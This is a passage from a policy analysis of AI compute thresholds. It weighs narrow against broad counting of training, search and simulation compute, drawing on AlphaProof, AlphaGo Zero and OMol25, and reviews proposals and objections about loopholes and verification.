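After its main training, AlphaProof used 129,000 TPU-days on its largest olympiad test, or between 1.0 × 10²⁴ and 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 10% to 40% utilisation. Because this test changed the network's weights, it fits the MIRI draft's definition of a training run and could exceed the ban's threshold by itself. An ordinary tree search would face no limit, even if it had the same purpose and used the same chips and number of operations.

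Existing laws also leave out this kind of compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate the use of AI models, compares current threshold rules and finds that none imposes an obligation on inference (running a trained model).

### The case for broad counting

A narrow count can miss almost everything a project spent, which is one reason to count broadly. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP of training at roughly $7 million. At that rate, the operations used for OMol25 would cost about $170,000, but at commercial CPU prices the calculations would have cost $330 million, about 2,000 times as much. A narrow count of DPA4-Pro excludes these calculations, and adding them in FLOP still greatly understates their cost.

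Regulators who care about cost could set the threshold in money instead. Erben and colleagues consider this feasible but see two difficulties. The threshold would need regular adjustment because computing gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 each year, and nobody has settled whether to include the cost of staff and failed experiments. A third difficulty, in the case of OMol25, is how to price servers that would otherwise have been idle.

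Broad counting also leaves fewer ways to avoid a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine methods that produce an equally capable model with less training compute:

- Reusing a model's knowledge, for instance by training a new model on its outputs, can save up to about 90% of the compute.
- Expanding a small trained model into a larger one can save 20% to 76%.
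- Using more compute for each request can replace some of the training.

For a model that learned from another, they would lower the threshold by a factor of ten instead of adding the teacher's compute. A European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to 10²⁴, so a student trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed it. Unlike Aguirre's method, this doesn't count the same teacher again for every student. But they acknowledge that the estimated savings come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them, and that the threshold would be unfairly low for a student that saved much less than 90%.

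Their proposal for heavy use is harder to apply. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request is equivalent to about 100 times more training. For mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the normal compute per request is equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. A regulator would add this equivalent to the model's total.

AlphaProof's largest setting uses 360,000 times as much compute per problem as its smallest. If the smallest counts as normal, applying the mathematics estimate would raise AlphaProof's total from 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP of gradient updates to at least 1.5 × 10²⁶, above California's threshold. Nobody has trained AlphaProof with 1,000 times the compute to see whether that is equivalent to the extra search. The same weights would also be above or below the threshold depending on how long someone ran the search.

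Pistillo and Villalobos argue that heavy use of inference makes every request more expensive, so developers may not find it a worthwhile way around the rules. They add that regulators would have to watch hundreds of smaller models. Erben and colleagues would leave inference out of thresholds for developers because the model's users often decide how much search to run.

Broad counts can also be easier to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent way to verify them. An inspector with access to a developer's machines can measure how many operations they performed, but would need the developer's records to separate gradient updates from self-play. Erben and colleagues note that a hardware estimate can therefore serve as an upper limit on the declared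 total.

This works well for AlphaGo Zero, since DeepMind generated the games and trained the network in one project, but not for DPA4-Pro, which relies on simulations that ran months or years earlier on another company's servers. Aguirre's total is the most complete of the five, but it is the hardest to check for such a model.

### Objections and replies

Regulators chose their thresholds with language models in mind. The European Commission based its 10²³ threshold on eight models with roughly a billion parameters: seven language models and one image generator. None of the calculations included search or simulation, so the fact that AlphaGo Zero's total is three times this threshold is weak evidence of whether its abilities are comparable.

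According to Erben and colleagues, Sara Hooker's 2024 paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* argues that the relationship between compute and ability is becoming less predictable even for language models, with smaller models often outperforming larger ones. She also points out, in a passage that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, that thresholds ignore many improvements because these add nothing to training FLOP. Her criticism gives some support to both sides, because a narrow count misses important sources of ability, while a broad one adds together operations that contribute very different amounts to it.

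Erben and colleagues reply that a threshold only needs to pick out the most advanced models, and that the EU can designate a smaller model if its abilities warrant it. They also recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year. In a 2024 paper cited by Scholefield and colleagues, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler describe thresholds as an "initial filter" and suggest revising them as often as every couple of months. Counting too much compute is a smaller problem if crossing the threshold leads to closer examination than if it leads to an outright ban.

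These replies are more convincing for language models than for self-play. If a language model trains once on all the text it generates during reinforcement learning, generation adds a third to the compute of that stage, so a threshold set without counting generation is still roughly right. Counting AlphaGo Zero's search multiplies its total compute by more than 500, which is too large a change for any routine revision of a threshold to make up for.

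Another objection is that broad counting adds the whole simulation to the total for every model trained on OMol25. This would be a serious error in an estimate of the industry's total compute, but a threshold applies to each model separately. The practical problem is that even a tiny model trained on the full dataset would count as about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Regulators could receive 20 reports about a simulation that ran once, most of them from groups that didn't help run it.

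Whether this covers ordinary science depends on the threshold as well as the count. Aguirre would require registration only above 10²⁵ FLOP, about 40 times DPA4-Pro's broad total. If the MIRI draft used his accounting with its own threshold of 10²² FLOP, every model trained on the full OMol25 dataset would need approval. MIRI says it doesn't want thresholds low enough to interfere with computing unrelated to AI, and the draft allows exceptions for particular uses.

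A rule can exempt scientific models by limiting which models it covers, without changing how compute is counted. The Commission's guidelines exempt models of physical systems this way, but their test depends partly on what the model can do, which is certain only after training. The MIRI draft requires a decision before a run begins, so that decision would have to rely on the developer's stated purpose for the model and on inspections of the code and data.

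Developers also object to the work of tracking compute. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned response to the Commission's consultation in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that developers rarely train on a whole synthetic dataset and cannot isolate the compute spent generating the part they use. The Commission's rule for private data avoids this problem because it also counts the compute spent on rejected samples.

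The systems in the table also suggest that large generation projects are often easy to track. DeepMind reported AlphaGo Zero's game count and simulations per move, as well as AlphaProof's TPU-days, and Meta reported OMol25's core-hours. Converting these records into operations is harder, especially for CPUs.
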